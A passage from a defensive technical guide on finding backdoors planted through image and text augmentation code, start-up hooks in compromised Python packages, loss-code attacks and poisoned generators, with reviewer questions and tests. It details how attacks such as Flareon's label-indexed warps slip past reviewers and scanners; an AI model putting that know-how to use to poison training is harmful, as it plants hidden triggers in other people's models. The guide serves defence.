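The comparison also turned up harmless differences. Four other settings files contained a line missing from the repository, but earlier clean releases had the same change. The official label for version 1.107.0 pointed to a commit whose settings gave the version as 1.108.0. Singh therefore compared file hashes with the repository's history and found that a later commit was the closest match. A reviewer can save time by making the same comparison for the previous release and focusing on the new differences.

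Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* treats the March attack as another example of the danger of a package that does not match its source.

A wheel's inventory also gives a hash for each file, so a reviewer can detect changes made after installation. The reviewer cannot use these hashes to detect files that were malicious from the start, because whoever builds the wheel also produces the inventory.

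Compiled extensions are harder to compare because building the same source twice often produces slightly different files, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. If the source is available, the simplest solution is to review it, compile it in a clean environment and use that copy. Without the source, the reviewer can replace the extension with a readable Python version, which is usually slower, or rely on tests of the extension's behaviour.

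### Finding start-up hooks and replaced functions

Each time Python starts, it normally processes the `.pth` files in `site-packages`, the folder where `pip` installs packages. These files mostly add folders to Python's search path, but Python executes any line in them that begins with `import`. It also loads the `sitecustomize` module if it exists.

LiteLLM 1.107.0 used both mechanisms. `cook.pth` contained only `import cook`, which ran a credential stealer. `sitecustomize.py` started a background process that ran the stealer again every hour and downloaded further code to execute. Singh calls this second program a backdoor in the computer-security sense of a hidden way to control a machine, which is unrelated to a backdoor in a trained model. In *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (2026), Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues at Microsoft also identify start-up hooks as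 the route for the theft.

A month later, attackers used a `.pth` file again. On November 17, 2026, they published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that both versions were gone from PyPI within an hour of the first upload, and that how the attackers got in was still unconfirmed that day. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the malicious versions stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for two services that build software automatically. This attack did not poison training either. *Microsoft Agent Framework* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) relays Microsoft's advice to rebuild affected environments and replace any credentials those environments may have exposed.

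The start-up files `agent_framework_meta.pth` and `af_runtime_diag.pth` have routine-looking names, so a reviewer should read every `.pth` file. Some legitimate packages also use `import` lines in these files, and each such line needs an explanation. `pip` is a Python program, so even using it to check a package's version can trigger a malicious hook. A reviewer can avoid this by using ordinary file tools or by starting Python with the option `-S`, which skips these start-up steps.

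Malicious code can also wait until a program imports its package. LiteLLM describes a compromised version of the `mistralai` package from May 2026 that worked this way. An imported package can replace other packages' functions or attach its own functions, called hooks, to a PyTorch model. Hooks can read or alter gradients during training. The reviewer should search the listed packages for code that assigns to another package's functions, and check which hooks are attached to the model once training has begun.

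### Recording where each function came from

The final step is to record which file supplied each augmentation function in the running process. This check and the details below are inferences from how Python works. Suppose an invented package called `colourtools` has replaced the TorchVision `rotate` function that a pipeline uses.

| What the reviewer records | Original function | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
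| Function name | `rotate` | `rotate` |
| Stated module | `torchvision.transforms.functional` | `torchvision.transforms.functional` |
| Hash of TorchVision's file on disk | Correct | Correct |
| File that supplied the running code | `torchvision/transforms/functional.py` | `colourtools/fast.py` |

Only the last row shows the replacement. Python's `functools.wraps` copies the original function's name and module to the wrapper, so neither is reliable evidence of which code runs. For functions written in Python, `__code__.co_filename` normally gives the path of the file the code came from. The reviewer should save this path with a hash of the file and compare both with a clean installation.

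The record also has to cover the functions that `rotate` calls, because an attacker could replace one of them without changing `rotate` itself. A short script can check every function in the augmentation library and report any whose code comes from an unexpected file. Compiled functions lack the attribute that identifies this file, so the reviewer records their extension file and its hash instead.

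A package could replace a function after the first few batches, so the checking script should run before training and at intervals during it. PyTorch's DataLoader can run augmentation in separate worker processes. Depending on the settings, each worker may start a new Python interpreter and trigger the start-up hooks again, so the script should run inside the workers as well as in the main process.

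Hostile code in the same process could falsify the results, including the recorded path. It is safer to run the augmentation in a new environment that contains only the reviewed packages and has no network access. If the output differs from the normal environment's output on the same images and random seed, something outside the reviewed code may be changing the result.

### Whether attackers have used augmentation backdoors

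The package attacks of 2026 show that criminals can get their code into the Python environments of AI developers, but not that anyone has used this access to plant a backdoor through augmentation. Rance and colleagues, and Qin and colleagues, demonstrated their attacks in laboratory experiments, as did Rahaman and colleagues with their runtime extension. We don't know whether anyone has used such an attack on a real training pipeline.

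Such an attack could also go unnoticed for much longer than a theft of credentials. A security researcher reported the malicious LiteLLM release less than half an hour after it reached PyPI, and within about four and a half hours the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials. A credential stealer has to send data out, and someone has to use that data for the theft to be worthwhile. Both steps leave evidence. Augmentation code that relabels or warps images needs no network connection, and its effect may stay hidden until someone presents the trigger to the finished model.

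## Reading the augmentation code

The attacks that Rance and colleagues and Qin and colleagues built suggest five questions to ask when reading the files that supply the augmentation. The first can be answered by glancing at the function's definition, while the last requires following values through the code. The list is inferred from how those attacks work and has not been tested. Harmless code can also produce a "yes" to any of the questions, so a "yes" is a reason to ask for an explanation, not proof of an attack.

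### Five questions for a reviewer

1. Does the function receive labels, and why? Rotation, blur and colour changes need only the image, so a label among the inputs needs a reason. Often there is one. CutMix and mixup have to combine labels, and a wrapper around a dataset normally handles each image and label as a pair. In object detection, the label includes the coordinates of a box around each object, and the box has to turn with the image. A mirror image of a "turn left" sign needs the label "turn right". Labels can also arrive indirectly. Many datasets keep each class in its own folder, so a function that receives the path `train/dog/0412.png` has the label too.

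2. Does any image operation depend on a label? The reviewer should look for a label that serves as an index, a condition in an `if` statement, a key to a dictionary or part of a random seed. Honest code may augment rare classes more heavily to balance a dataset, or avoid turning a handwritten 6 upside down because it would look like a 9. Some image generators take the class as an input. In each case, the programmer can explain what the class has to do with the operation. It is much harder to explain why every class should have its own slightly different blur.

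3. Does the code keep anything between calls, such as a step count, a model or gradients? A step counter would let malicious code run honestly for the first thousand batches and so pass a short test. But many training recipes strengthen augmentation as training proceeds, or switch off mixing for the last few passes, and they need a counter too. Some augmentations store recent images to combine with later ones. A loss function near AugMix is not alarming in itself, because AugMix's inventors paired it with an additional loss term, as Rance and colleagues mention. It becomes suspicious if the augmentation uses the loss to decide which images to return.

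4. Does it load weights or tables of numbers? AutoAugment uses a table of transformations that an earlier search found, and colour normalisation uses an average for each colour channel. The shape of a table can help to explain it. Three averages for three colour channels make sense, while a table of distortions with one entry per class does not. For anything larger, the reviewer needs to know who produced the numbers and whether someone else could produce them again.

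5. Where do the random values come from? Ordinary augmentation draws new values for each image from a stated range or distribution. Fixed seeds are common, since they make experiments repeatable, and each DataLoader worker may legitimately have its own. The reviewer has to follow each value from the line that draws it to the line that uses it, because code in between can replace it.

### The Flareon change line by line

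Qin and colleagues published a short augmentation function before and after an attacker adds Flareon. The original takes a batch of images and their labels, passes the images to `rand_augment`, and returns the results with the labels unchanged. `rand_augment` stands for RandAugment, a widely used method that applies randomly chosen transformations. Because the original function already takes labels, its first line is the same in both versions.

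| Line in the altered function | What it does |
|---|---|
| `aa_images = rand_augment(images)` | Runs the genuine augmentation, as before |
| `grid = identity_grid + pert_grid` | Adds small shifts to a grid of coordinates that would otherwise leave an image unchanged |
| `grid = grid.clamp(-1, 1)` | Keeps the coordinates inside the image |
| `fl_images = F.grid_sample(aa_images, grid[labels], align_corners=True)` | Selects a grid for each image by its label, and warps the image with it |
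| `mask = int(images.size(0) * prop)` | Calculates how many images should stay warped |
| `fl_images[mask:] = aa_images[mask:]` | Replaces the rest with their unwarped versions |
| `return fl_images, labels` | Returns the images with their original labels |

The telling part is `grid[labels]` in the fourth line, which selects each image's warp by its label. `grid` holds one warp for each class, so for three images with the labels 5, 0 and 5, the expression returns warps 5, 0 and 5. Both dogs receive the same warp and the airplane receives a different one on every pass through the dataset. This makes the warp a reliable sign of the class. If the line instead drew a new warp for each image, it would be an ordinary random distortion that carried no information about the class.

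A hurried reviewer could easily accept this change. Someone checking for false labels would see that the function returns `labels` unchanged. `grid_sample` is a standard PyTorch function that ordinary rotations and warps also use. `prop` looks like the usual setting for how often to apply an augmentation. At the default of 80%, a batch of 128 contains 102 warped images and 26 unwarped ones. The change adds no neural network, download or loss function, and `grid[labels]` appears where a reader expects a grid.

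The altered function also works as an augmentation. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 92.26% without augmentation and 95.35% with Flareon and RandAugment together. RandAugment alone reached 96.14%, but a user who had previously used no augmentation would still see an improvement. Besides disguising the attack, the genuine augmentation makes an object's normal features harder to learn, and the attack was much less effective without it.

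The snippet does not show where `pert_grid` comes from, so the reviewer has to look elsewhere to answer the fourth and fifth questions. In the standard version of Flareon, the code draws one random table of shifts per class before training and then keeps the tables fixed. The shifts are at most about half a pixel in each direction. For CIFAR-10, the tables contain 10 × 32 × 32 × 2 = 20,480 numbers, where 10 is the number of classes. A legitimate elastic distortion does not need the number of classes, although CutMix uses it to set the number of columns in its table of soft labels.

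Anyone who wants to use the backdoor later has to reproduce these warps, so a real attack would probably include a file of shifts or a fixed random seed. A reviewer could find either. This is an inference, because Qin and colleagues ran both the attack and the training, so they always had the warps.

Another version of Flareon learns its warps instead of keeping the random ones it starts with. This roughly halved the change to each CIFAR-10 image while keeping attack success above 94%. The code is easier to spot, however, because it adjusts `pert_grid` using gradients from the model's loss and stops after the first sixtieth of the training steps. A random warp doesn't need a step count, a gradient or a table that changes during training.

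### What the other attacks look like in source code

The relabelling attack is the easiest to find by reading, because the code has to change labels. Searching for `labels = 0` could miss it, because code can produce a zero in other ways, such as multiplying the labels by an array of ones and zeros. Tracing the returned labels back through the function is safer. In a label-preserving augmentation, the trace should lead straight to the input labels.

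The malicious AugMix starts by drawing its mixing proportions from the Dirichlet and Beta distributions, as standard AugMix does. It then adjusts the proportions many times before using them, so a reviewer who stopped reading after the draw would answer the fifth question incorrectly. The code also has to create an openly poisoned copy of the batch, with a trigger and false labels, to calculate the gradient it is designed to imitate. The function never returns this copy, so a check of its output would not find it, but the lines that stamp the trigger and change the labels are in the source. The code also needs the true labels to calculate a loss, whereas standard AugMix needs only images.

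Someone reading the code for the DAGAN attack can tell only that it loads a generator and runs it. The generator is a neural network, which is a long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers to multiply by. For example, the step `output = w1 * a + w2 * b` returns `a` if the weights are 1 and 0, but `b` if they are 0 and 1, although the code is identical. A generator combines a very large number of such steps, and neither the code for a step nor any single weight would reveal that the generator turns a 1 into a 0 with a trigger. Rance and colleagues conclude that inspecting the code cannot detect this attack.

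They also suggest that an attacker could use one of the generator's random inputs to determine when to add the trigger. The code would then draw ordinary random numbers and pass them to the generator as usual, so the fifth question would not help either.

Reading the code is still useful here because the reviewer learns that a weight file needs separate attention. The behaviour comes from the generator's training, so a team that can obtain the training code and data could review both and train its own copy. Otherwise, the team can only examine the generated images and the final classifier.

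### Human reviewers, scanners and language models

Expert review is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. In 2026 VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. Decades of expert review had missed them, as had millions of hours of fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. An augmentation function is usually much shorter than the large, established projects that contained these flaws, but the result still shows that a library's popularity and age are poor evidence that anyone has read the relevant line carefully.

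Static analysis examines code automatically without running it. Scanners for malicious packages look for signs such as code that reads password files, contacts an unfamiliar server or unpacks hidden instructions. These signs are useful for detecting a credential stealer like the one in LiteLLM, but the lines that Flareon adds only do arithmetic on images, so there is little reason to expect such a scanner to flag them. There appears to be no test from 2025 or 2026 of a package scanner on an augmentation backdoor. In the closest result, Rahaman and colleagues tried five malware scanners on their malicious runtime extension, and none detected it.

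Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as cases where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. A tool can catch a memory error that crashes the program, but a warp that depends on the label breaks only an unwritten rule, and training continues normally.

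A team could encode that rule using taint analysis, an established form of static analysis that marks a value and follows everything the program calculates from it. If the analyser marked the labels, it would follow them through `grid[labels]` to the returned images in Flareon, and through the loss and the gradients to the mixing proportions in the malicious AugMix. Honest CutMix and mixup should usually pass, since they combine the labels without using them to choose pixels. The analyser would find nothing in the DAGAN code, and it might lose track of labels in Python programs that replace functions while running. This use of taint analysis is also an inference, with no published test on augmentation code.

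Language models can review code without rules written in advance. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* gives figures up to May 2026 for another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model examined 281 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms checked 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. Few of the checked findings were therefore false alarms, but these figures don't measure how many flaws the model missed.

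The remaining 21,119 findings had no outside review, which Anthropic attributes to a shortage of reviewers. Repairs have also lagged behind reports. By November 2, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). A team that runs a model over its whole Python environment could face a similar backlog, so it would do better to start with the few files that can alter a batch.

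Deliberate sabotage is a harder test for auditors than accidental flaws. On a 2026 benchmark that mixed honest and sabotaged machine-learning code, the best auditor scored an AUROC of 0.77 and found the right fix 42% of the time. Guessing would score an AUROC of 0.5, and perfectly separating honest from sabotaged code would score 1.

How a reviewer words a request to a language model may matter. In its research on logic bugs, Anthropic compared four ways of using language models and found that the simplest methods worked best. At Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when the company asked for a mathematical proof that the code was correct, according to Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026). The two results are compatible, because a request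 for a proof can itself be a simple prompt.

For augmentation, this suggests asking the model to prove a specific claim. If asked only "Is this code safe?", the model may answer from a general impression, and Flareon's code looks safe at a glance. A reviewer could instead ask the model to show, line by line, that the output image would be the same for any label. In Flareon, that argument fails at `grid[labels]`, and a person can check that line in a few seconds.

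### Proving properties of the code

Formal verification takes this idea further. Someone writes a specification, which is an exact statement of what a program should do, and constructs a mathematical proof that the program satisfies it for every permitted input, not just the inputs someone tested. A proof-checking program such as Lean or Rocq then confirms each step.

Until recently, formal verification took years of expert work, so few projects could do it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project converted existing fuzzing tests into specifications, and Claude found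 and fixed hundreds of errors.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the main proofs cover 239 test programs. They show that each program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for inputs under 64 MB and on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. An augmentation library could pass the memory-safety part of such a proof and still contain Flareon, which does not crash or misuse memory.

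The assertions can help prove something more relevant. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into a program, and the program stops if the condition is false. A test program could augment the same image twice, with the same random values but different labels, and assert that the two output images match. The label-swap test does this for a sample of images. A proof that the assertion never fails would extend the result to every image and every pair of labels within the size limit. The limit is generous, since a batch of 128 colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels takes about 19 MB at one byte per colour value. No published project appears to have produced such a proof for augmentation code.

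Several properties of label-preserving augmentation can be stated precisely enough to prove. Let *A*(*x*, *y*, *r*) be the augmentation's output for an image *x*, a label *y* and random values *r*.

- The label stays the same: for all *x*, *y* and *r*, the returned label is *y*.
- The image does not depend on the label: for all *x*, *r*, *y*₁ and *y*₂, *A*(*x*, *y*₁, *r*) and *A*(*x*, *y*₂, *r*) contain the same image.
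- The code has no memory: *A*(*x*, *y*, *r*) is the same whatever the function processed before.

The table applies them to the published attacks. The results are inferences from the pseudocode and descriptions.

| Attack | Label stays the same | Image does not depend on the label | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling transformed images | Violated | Holds | Holds |
| DAGAN | Holds | Holds | Holds |
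| AugMix | Holds | Violated | Violated |
| Flareon with fixed warps | Holds | Violated | Holds |
| Flareon with learned warps | Holds | Violated | Violated |

Some code without a backdoor would fail too. An augmentation that grows stronger during training keeps state between calls, so its specification would have to include the step number as an input. A specification can also limit a setting. For example, requiring every rotation angle to lie between −15° and 15° would rule out the 45° trigger. For CutMix, it can state how the label weights must be calculated from the areas of the two images. OpenNET reports that the Anthropic project produced a comparable proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the format.

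The DAGAN attack satisfies all three properties. It violates a different one, that a generated image should show the same kind of object as the original, but nobody has an exact mathematical definition of, for example, an image that shows a 1. The most general requirement, that training on the output should not create a backdoor, would have to cover the model, the dataset and the entire training run as well as the augmentation.

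Python makes even the precise properties harder to prove. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) points out that the language has no precise written definition, and that in practice it is defined by the behavior of its standard interpreter, CPython. Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean and test each copy against the real interpreter on tens of thousands of inputs. By November, 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython, had passed review. The work also led to 418 bug reports. Augmentation code usually depends on compiled libraries as well, and sometimes on a graphics processor, so a complete proof would need a model of those too.

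Proofs about compiled code don't require defining the source language or trusting the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 2026) describes a proof covering everything a Linux process does while it runs one complete program for x86, a processor type much more widely used than RISC-V. A Python training environment contains far more code than one self-contained program, so proofs of individual augmentation functions are more realistic for now.

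A valid proof can also prove the wrong thing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. First, the mathematical model may not match the real code. On one benchmark, mathematical models written by leading AI systems scored near 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the software they described. Second, the specification may not express what its author wanted. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system had to formalise the false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The system made *x* a whole number, and because no whole number satisfies the first equation, the false claim became provable.

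An augmentation proof could go wrong in the same way. If the specification requires that the image not depend on the label, but an assumption elsewhere limits the dataset to one class, Flareon would satisfy the specification because `grid[labels]` would always select the same warp. A reviewer who receives a proof therefore still has to read the specification and its assumptions, though these may be much shorter than the code.

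In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write the proofs for parts of the compression library liblzma, while people kept control of the models and specifications. A proof about the clean source would not have covered the backdoor that an attacker put into liblzma in 2024, because the attacker inserted it through the build process.

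A team can get some of the same protection with less work by controlling what the augmentation receives. It could run a label-preserving augmentation in a separate process that receives only images and random seeds, without file names or labels, and then attach the stored labels to the returned images. The relabelling attack would have no labels to change. Flareon would need a classifier to determine each image's class, and a reviewer could find that classifier. This would not stop the DAGAN attack, because its generator needs only the image. CutMix and mixup would also need changes to work this way, because they must report which images they combined and in what proportions.

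## Testing the augmentation by running it

A reviewer who cannot read a compiled extension or interpret a generator's weights can still run them and examine the output. The four tests below are based on how the published attacks work. Nobody appears to have published a trial of these tests on backdoored augmentation code, so the descriptions of what each would catch are inferences. The tests are easiest to run on a CPU. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that training results on a GPU are hard to test because they vary with the hardware and with randomness in the operating system.

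### Comparing outputs with a reference implementation

A reference implementation is a separately written or previously reviewed version of an augmentation. Given the same image and settings, the code under test should return almost the same image as the reference. Ordinary software tests can be much looser. In three of the most popular PyTorch repositories, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found tests that checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

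The tester records the settings that the suspect code used, such as a rotation of 12.3°, and passes them to the reference. Using the same random seed for both versions is not enough, because they may draw their random values in a different order.

```
for each batch of images and labels:
    output, settings = run_and_record(suspect_augment, images, labels)
    expected = reference_augment(images, settings)
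    if largest absolute difference(output, expected) > tolerance:
        report the batch and its settings
```

`suspect_augment` has to be the outermost function, the one the training script calls. Flareon's published code calls the genuine RandAugment and warps the images afterwards, so testing RandAugment alone would miss the backdoor.

Two backdoor-free implementations rarely agree to the last digit. They can differ much more if they fill in missing corners or blend neighbouring pixels in different ways, so the tester should match those options first. The tester can then compare two trusted versions to see how much difference is normal, and set the tolerance just above that. For pixel values stored as decimals between 0 and 1, 0.0001 is a reasonable starting point.

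Flareon shows why the tolerance should be tight. Qin and colleagues measured the distance between the original CIFAR-10 images and the versions it warped. The table converts these distances into a typical change per colour value (the root mean square), on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Flareon version | Typical change | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random warps, default strength | 7.6 | 97.88% |
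| Learned warps, weakest limit on size | 4.0 | 94.31% |
| Learned warps, middle limit | 3.1 | 91.76% |
| Learned warps, strictest limit | 1.8 | 84.23% |

A tester who allowed an average difference of two levels would miss the last version. On the CelebA face images, learned warps succeeded 99.40% of the time with a far smaller change, about half a level at most if the images were no smaller than CIFAR-10's. Converting the images to whole numbers before comparing them could round away much of that change. The test also uses the largest difference instead of the average, because a trigger patch may cover only a few pixels.

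The relabelling attack would pass this test, since its images are genuine and only the labels are false. Whether the test catches the malicious AugMix depends on when the tester records the settings. Its images match the mixing proportions it finally applies but not the ones it first draws, so recording both would expose the substitution. A learned generator has no exact reference, because even two clean generators trained on the same data would produce different images.

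### The label-swap test

The label-swap test checks that a label-preserving augmentation returns the same images when only the labels change. This version tries every class:

```
save the augmentation's state and the random seed
for each class k:
    restore the state and the seed
    output[k] = images returned by augment(images, all labels set to k)
if any two outputs differ: report the classes and the images
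```

The tester should first run the code twice with the same labels and seed. If the outputs differ, the code has a source of randomness that the seed does not control, and the tester has to fix that before the test results can be trusted. File paths should stay the same or change along with the labels, since a folder name can reveal the class.

Flareon should fail this test immediately. In the earlier example, the warp for class 5 moved the sampling point by a quarter of a pixel, which changed a pixel's brightness from 100 to 105. If the warp for class 0 moved the sampling point by a tenth of a pixel, the same pixel would become 102.

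Flareon warps 80% of each batch, rounded down, so it leaves a batch of one image unwarped whatever the label. A test that runs on one image at a time would therefore miss the backdoor. The test should use batches of the size used in training and change the labels at every position.

The malicious AugMix should also fail this test, because it uses the labels to calculate gradients. Suppose its stand-in model assigns a dog photograph probabilities of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for airplane. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for each class's score is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the label. The label "dog" therefore gives gradients of −0.3 for dog and 0.3 for airplane, while "airplane" gives 0.7 and −0.7. The code uses these gradients to adjust the mixing proportions, so changing the label changes the pixels it returns.

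However, the published attack manipulated only ten batches, after ten clean passes through the data, so a test of newly loaded code would show only normal AugMix behavior. To catch the attack, the tester has to repeat the swap during a full training run, each time copying the augmentation's complete state, including any model it keeps.

Some attacks add a trigger only when the label is one particular class. The generation code in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* adds its trigger with a probability of 20% when the label is the target class, and never otherwise. If the target were airplane, swapping "dog" for "ship" would reveal nothing. Trying every class solves this, but the tester also needs several seeds because the trigger is added at random. A single image with the target label has an 80% chance of getting no trigger on one run, and about a 1%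 chance of getting none in 20 runs.

The test misses the DAGAN attack because that generator receives no label and detects a 1 from the picture alone. Swapping the picture instead of the label would not help, because a clean generator's output also changes with the picture.

The label-swap test has the opposite problem with generators that take a class as input. Even a generator without a backdoor must produce a dog for the label "dog" and a ship for "ship", so the test would always show a difference.

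### Comparing parameters with their documented distributions

An augmentation library's documentation usually gives the range or distribution of its random settings. The tester can record the settings applied to each image and check whether they match the documentation.

```
for each batch:
    record the settings applied to each image
    check that every setting lies in its documented range
    gap = largest difference between the observed and documented
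          shares of settings below any given value
    if gap > threshold: report the batch
```

The comparison in the last three steps is a standard statistical method called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For simple attacks, a histogram is enough. If the documentation gives the range of angles as −15° to 15°, but a fifth of the images have an angle of exactly 45°, the histogram will show an isolated spike at 45°.

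Testing AugMix requires more care. It draws the proportions for its chains of transformations from a Dirichlet distribution, which gives non-negative numbers that add up to 1. It draws the mixture's share of the final image, a number between 0 and 1, from a Beta distribution. When the settings of both distributions are 1, every combination of proportions is equally likely, and so is every share.

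With three chains, the first should then receive more than half of the weight in (1 − 0.5)² = 25% of images. Among 4,000 images, the expected count is 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 27. A count of 1,200 would be more than seven standard deviations above the expected count.

The attack by Rance and colleagues could distort these numbers considerably. It made 200 adjustments with a step size of about 0.001, so each proportion could move by roughly 0.2, while the average proportion across 20 chains is only 0.05. Their pseudocode also has no step to keep the adjusted proportions positive or make them add up to 1 again. A range check would catch the resulting invalid values. But they describe the resulting images as ones that ordinary AugMix could produce, so their code may correct the proportions.

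Pooling the settings from the whole run would hide the attack. Ten manipulated batches of 128 contain 1,280 of about 501,000 images, or 0.26%, and could shift the overall distribution by no more than that. Testing each batch separately avoids this problem but produces false alarms. At the usual 5% level, the threshold for 128 images is a gap of about 0.12, and about 196 of the 3,920 batches in a run with no manipulation would exceed it. Raising the threshold to about 0.22 would give a false alarm in only one run out of 20 but would also miss smaller distortions. Ten suspicious batches in a row deserve attention even if each is below the stricter threshold.

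An attacker may also control the random numbers. In *DiffusionHijack*, You, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replaced the function that supplies a diffusion model's starting noise. The weights stayed as published, but when the user entered a prompt the attacker had anticipated, each of three versions of Stable Diffusion produced the attacker's chosen image in all 100 trials. The experiments covered image generation but not training classifiers on the generated images.

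You et al. call this attack inherently undetectable, by which they mean that weight audits and content filters cannot detect it. Running the generator several times with different seeds should reveal it, because the starting noise would repeat. Their defence supplies the noise from outside through the pipeline's `latents` setting, which bypasses the replaced function. They used a quantum random number generator but also list cheaper sources, such as the operating system's own. Saving the supplied noise makes the augmented images easier to reproduce and takes only about 65 KB per 512 × 512 image.

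### Profiling time and memory

A profiler records how long each part of a program takes, how much memory it uses and which operations it performs. Running one on the augmentation alone gives clearer results than timing the whole training step.

```
for each batch:
    start the profiler
    augment(images, labels)
    record time, peak memory and operations
report batches far slower than the typical batch
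report any backward pass or optimiser step
```

The malicious AugMix would be noticeably slow when it manipulates a batch. If one training step of a ResNet-50 takes 0.1 seconds, the 200 adjustments for that batch would take at least 20 seconds. The tester may be able to detect the attack before then, because it trains its stand-in model alongside the real one. Backward passes should therefore appear in the augmentation's profile from the first clean batches, while ordinary AugMix has none.

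Sources disagree about how useful profiling is. Qin and colleagues say that experienced developers could easily detect Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's loss-code attack because it doubles the number of passes through the model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that a user would need to know the normal time and memory use for the same hardware and batch size, which few popular frameworks publish. They also reduced the overhead by attacking only 10% of the batches and replacing half the examples in each.

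Counting operations avoids much of this disagreement. An augmentation that should only rotate and blur doesn't need a backward pass, however long the pass takes. An operation count would not expose Flareon with fixed warps, because its only extra work is the same kind of resampling that ordinary rotation does.

### Checking what a generator produces

For a learned generator, the team should instead check whether each image matches its label. An independent classifier can do this for many images. The team should train the classifier only on real images and keep its design private, because Al Nahian and colleagues got most of their mislabelled images past one recognition model by tuning a patch on another.

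The team should also break the results down by class. If half of the generated 1s are really 0s and every other digit is correct, the classifier will disagree with only 5% of all labels in a balanced set of ten digits. That could pass for ordinary generator error, but 50% disagreement among the 1s could not. The team can also look at the images. If half of the generated 1s are wrong, a random sample of ten has only a 0.1% chance of containing no 0s.

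A small sample of a generator's output can miss malicious images if they are rare. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) describes a diffusion model that produces malicious images for a chosen class at a rate the attacker controls, without unusual input from the user. The images come from another class and carry a small added pattern. The attack had high success rates against classifiers trained on the output, on CIFAR-10 and two traffic-sign datasets.

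If a fraction *r* of a class's images is malicious, the chance that *n* random images include none is (1 − *r*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a tester needs about 300 images when *r* is 1%, and about 3,000 when it is 0.1%. One of the traffic sign collections has 40 classes, so testing every class at the lower rate would require about 120,000 images, which is too many for a person to examine but feasible for a classifier.

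Aiken and colleagues also describe two earlier checks for low variety in generated images. UFID compares every pair of images and flags groups that are too similar, while Diff-Cleanse relies on the fact that triggers make a generator's output less diverse. Both checks suit an attack that always produces the same picture. *TEMPO-Diffusion*'s attack can use many pictures and put the pattern in several places, which probably makes it harder to detect this way.

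The classifier and the variety checks would do little against attacks that produce correctly labelled images, and overall quality scores don't help either. FID, a common quality score, measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, a clean CIFAR-10 generator scored 9.03 and one with the striped trigger scored 9.47. Two others, each with a finer trigger, scored 9.01 and 8.99, slightly better than the clean one.

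Another measure, the Inception Score, rose from 10.03 to 16.01 with the striped trigger, although the paper describes the scores as close. On a set of larger photographs, the same trigger lowered the score slightly, from 10.01 to 9.87. A tester could not interpret either change without a clean generator for comparison.

Cleaning the generated images only partly solves the problem. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* tested DataElixir, a defence that uses a diffusion model to remove triggers, and attack success on a small version of CIFAR-10 fell from 98.27% to 78.28%. People had also failed to spot these triggers at all, so a team that cannot establish where such a generator came from would be safer training its own or not using one.

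Language models can augment text by paraphrasing it. If the original is a negative film review, an independent sentiment classifier should still rate the paraphrase negative, and a person can compare a sample of originals and rewrites. But a rewrite can keep the meaning and still change the style. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) describes attackers who use a language model to paraphrase training texts in a subtle style that becomes the trigger, while the labels stay correct. The attackers ran the language model themselves, and there appears to be no published test of a poisoned rewriter that a victim uses for augmentation.

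To check a rewriter for a style backdoor, the team could test whether rewriting makes the label easier to guess from style alone. They could train a simple classifier on features such as sentence length, punctuation and common function words, once with the original texts and once with the rewritten ones. If accuracy rises from, say, 55% to 90%, the rewriter is probably giving each class its own style. This check is inferred from how the attack works, and it could miss an unusual style that appears in very few texts, since the accuracy might not change noticeably.

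### The loss-code attack and the trusted computational graph

Code outside the augmentation can also create poisoned examples during training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov hid theirs in the function that calculates the loss. It first calculates the ordinary loss for a batch. It then makes copies of the examples with a trigger and the attacker's label, runs the model on those too, and calculates a second loss. It returns a weighted sum:

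loss = α₀ × ordinary loss + α₁ × backdoor loss

The attacker doesn't know the model or the data, so they can't tune the weights α₀ and α₁ in advance. Instead, the code calculates them during training from the gradients of the two losses. For a model trained from scratch on ImageNet, accuracy on clean images was 65.3% with or without the attack, but the attack raised the share of triggered images classified as a hen from 0% to 99%.

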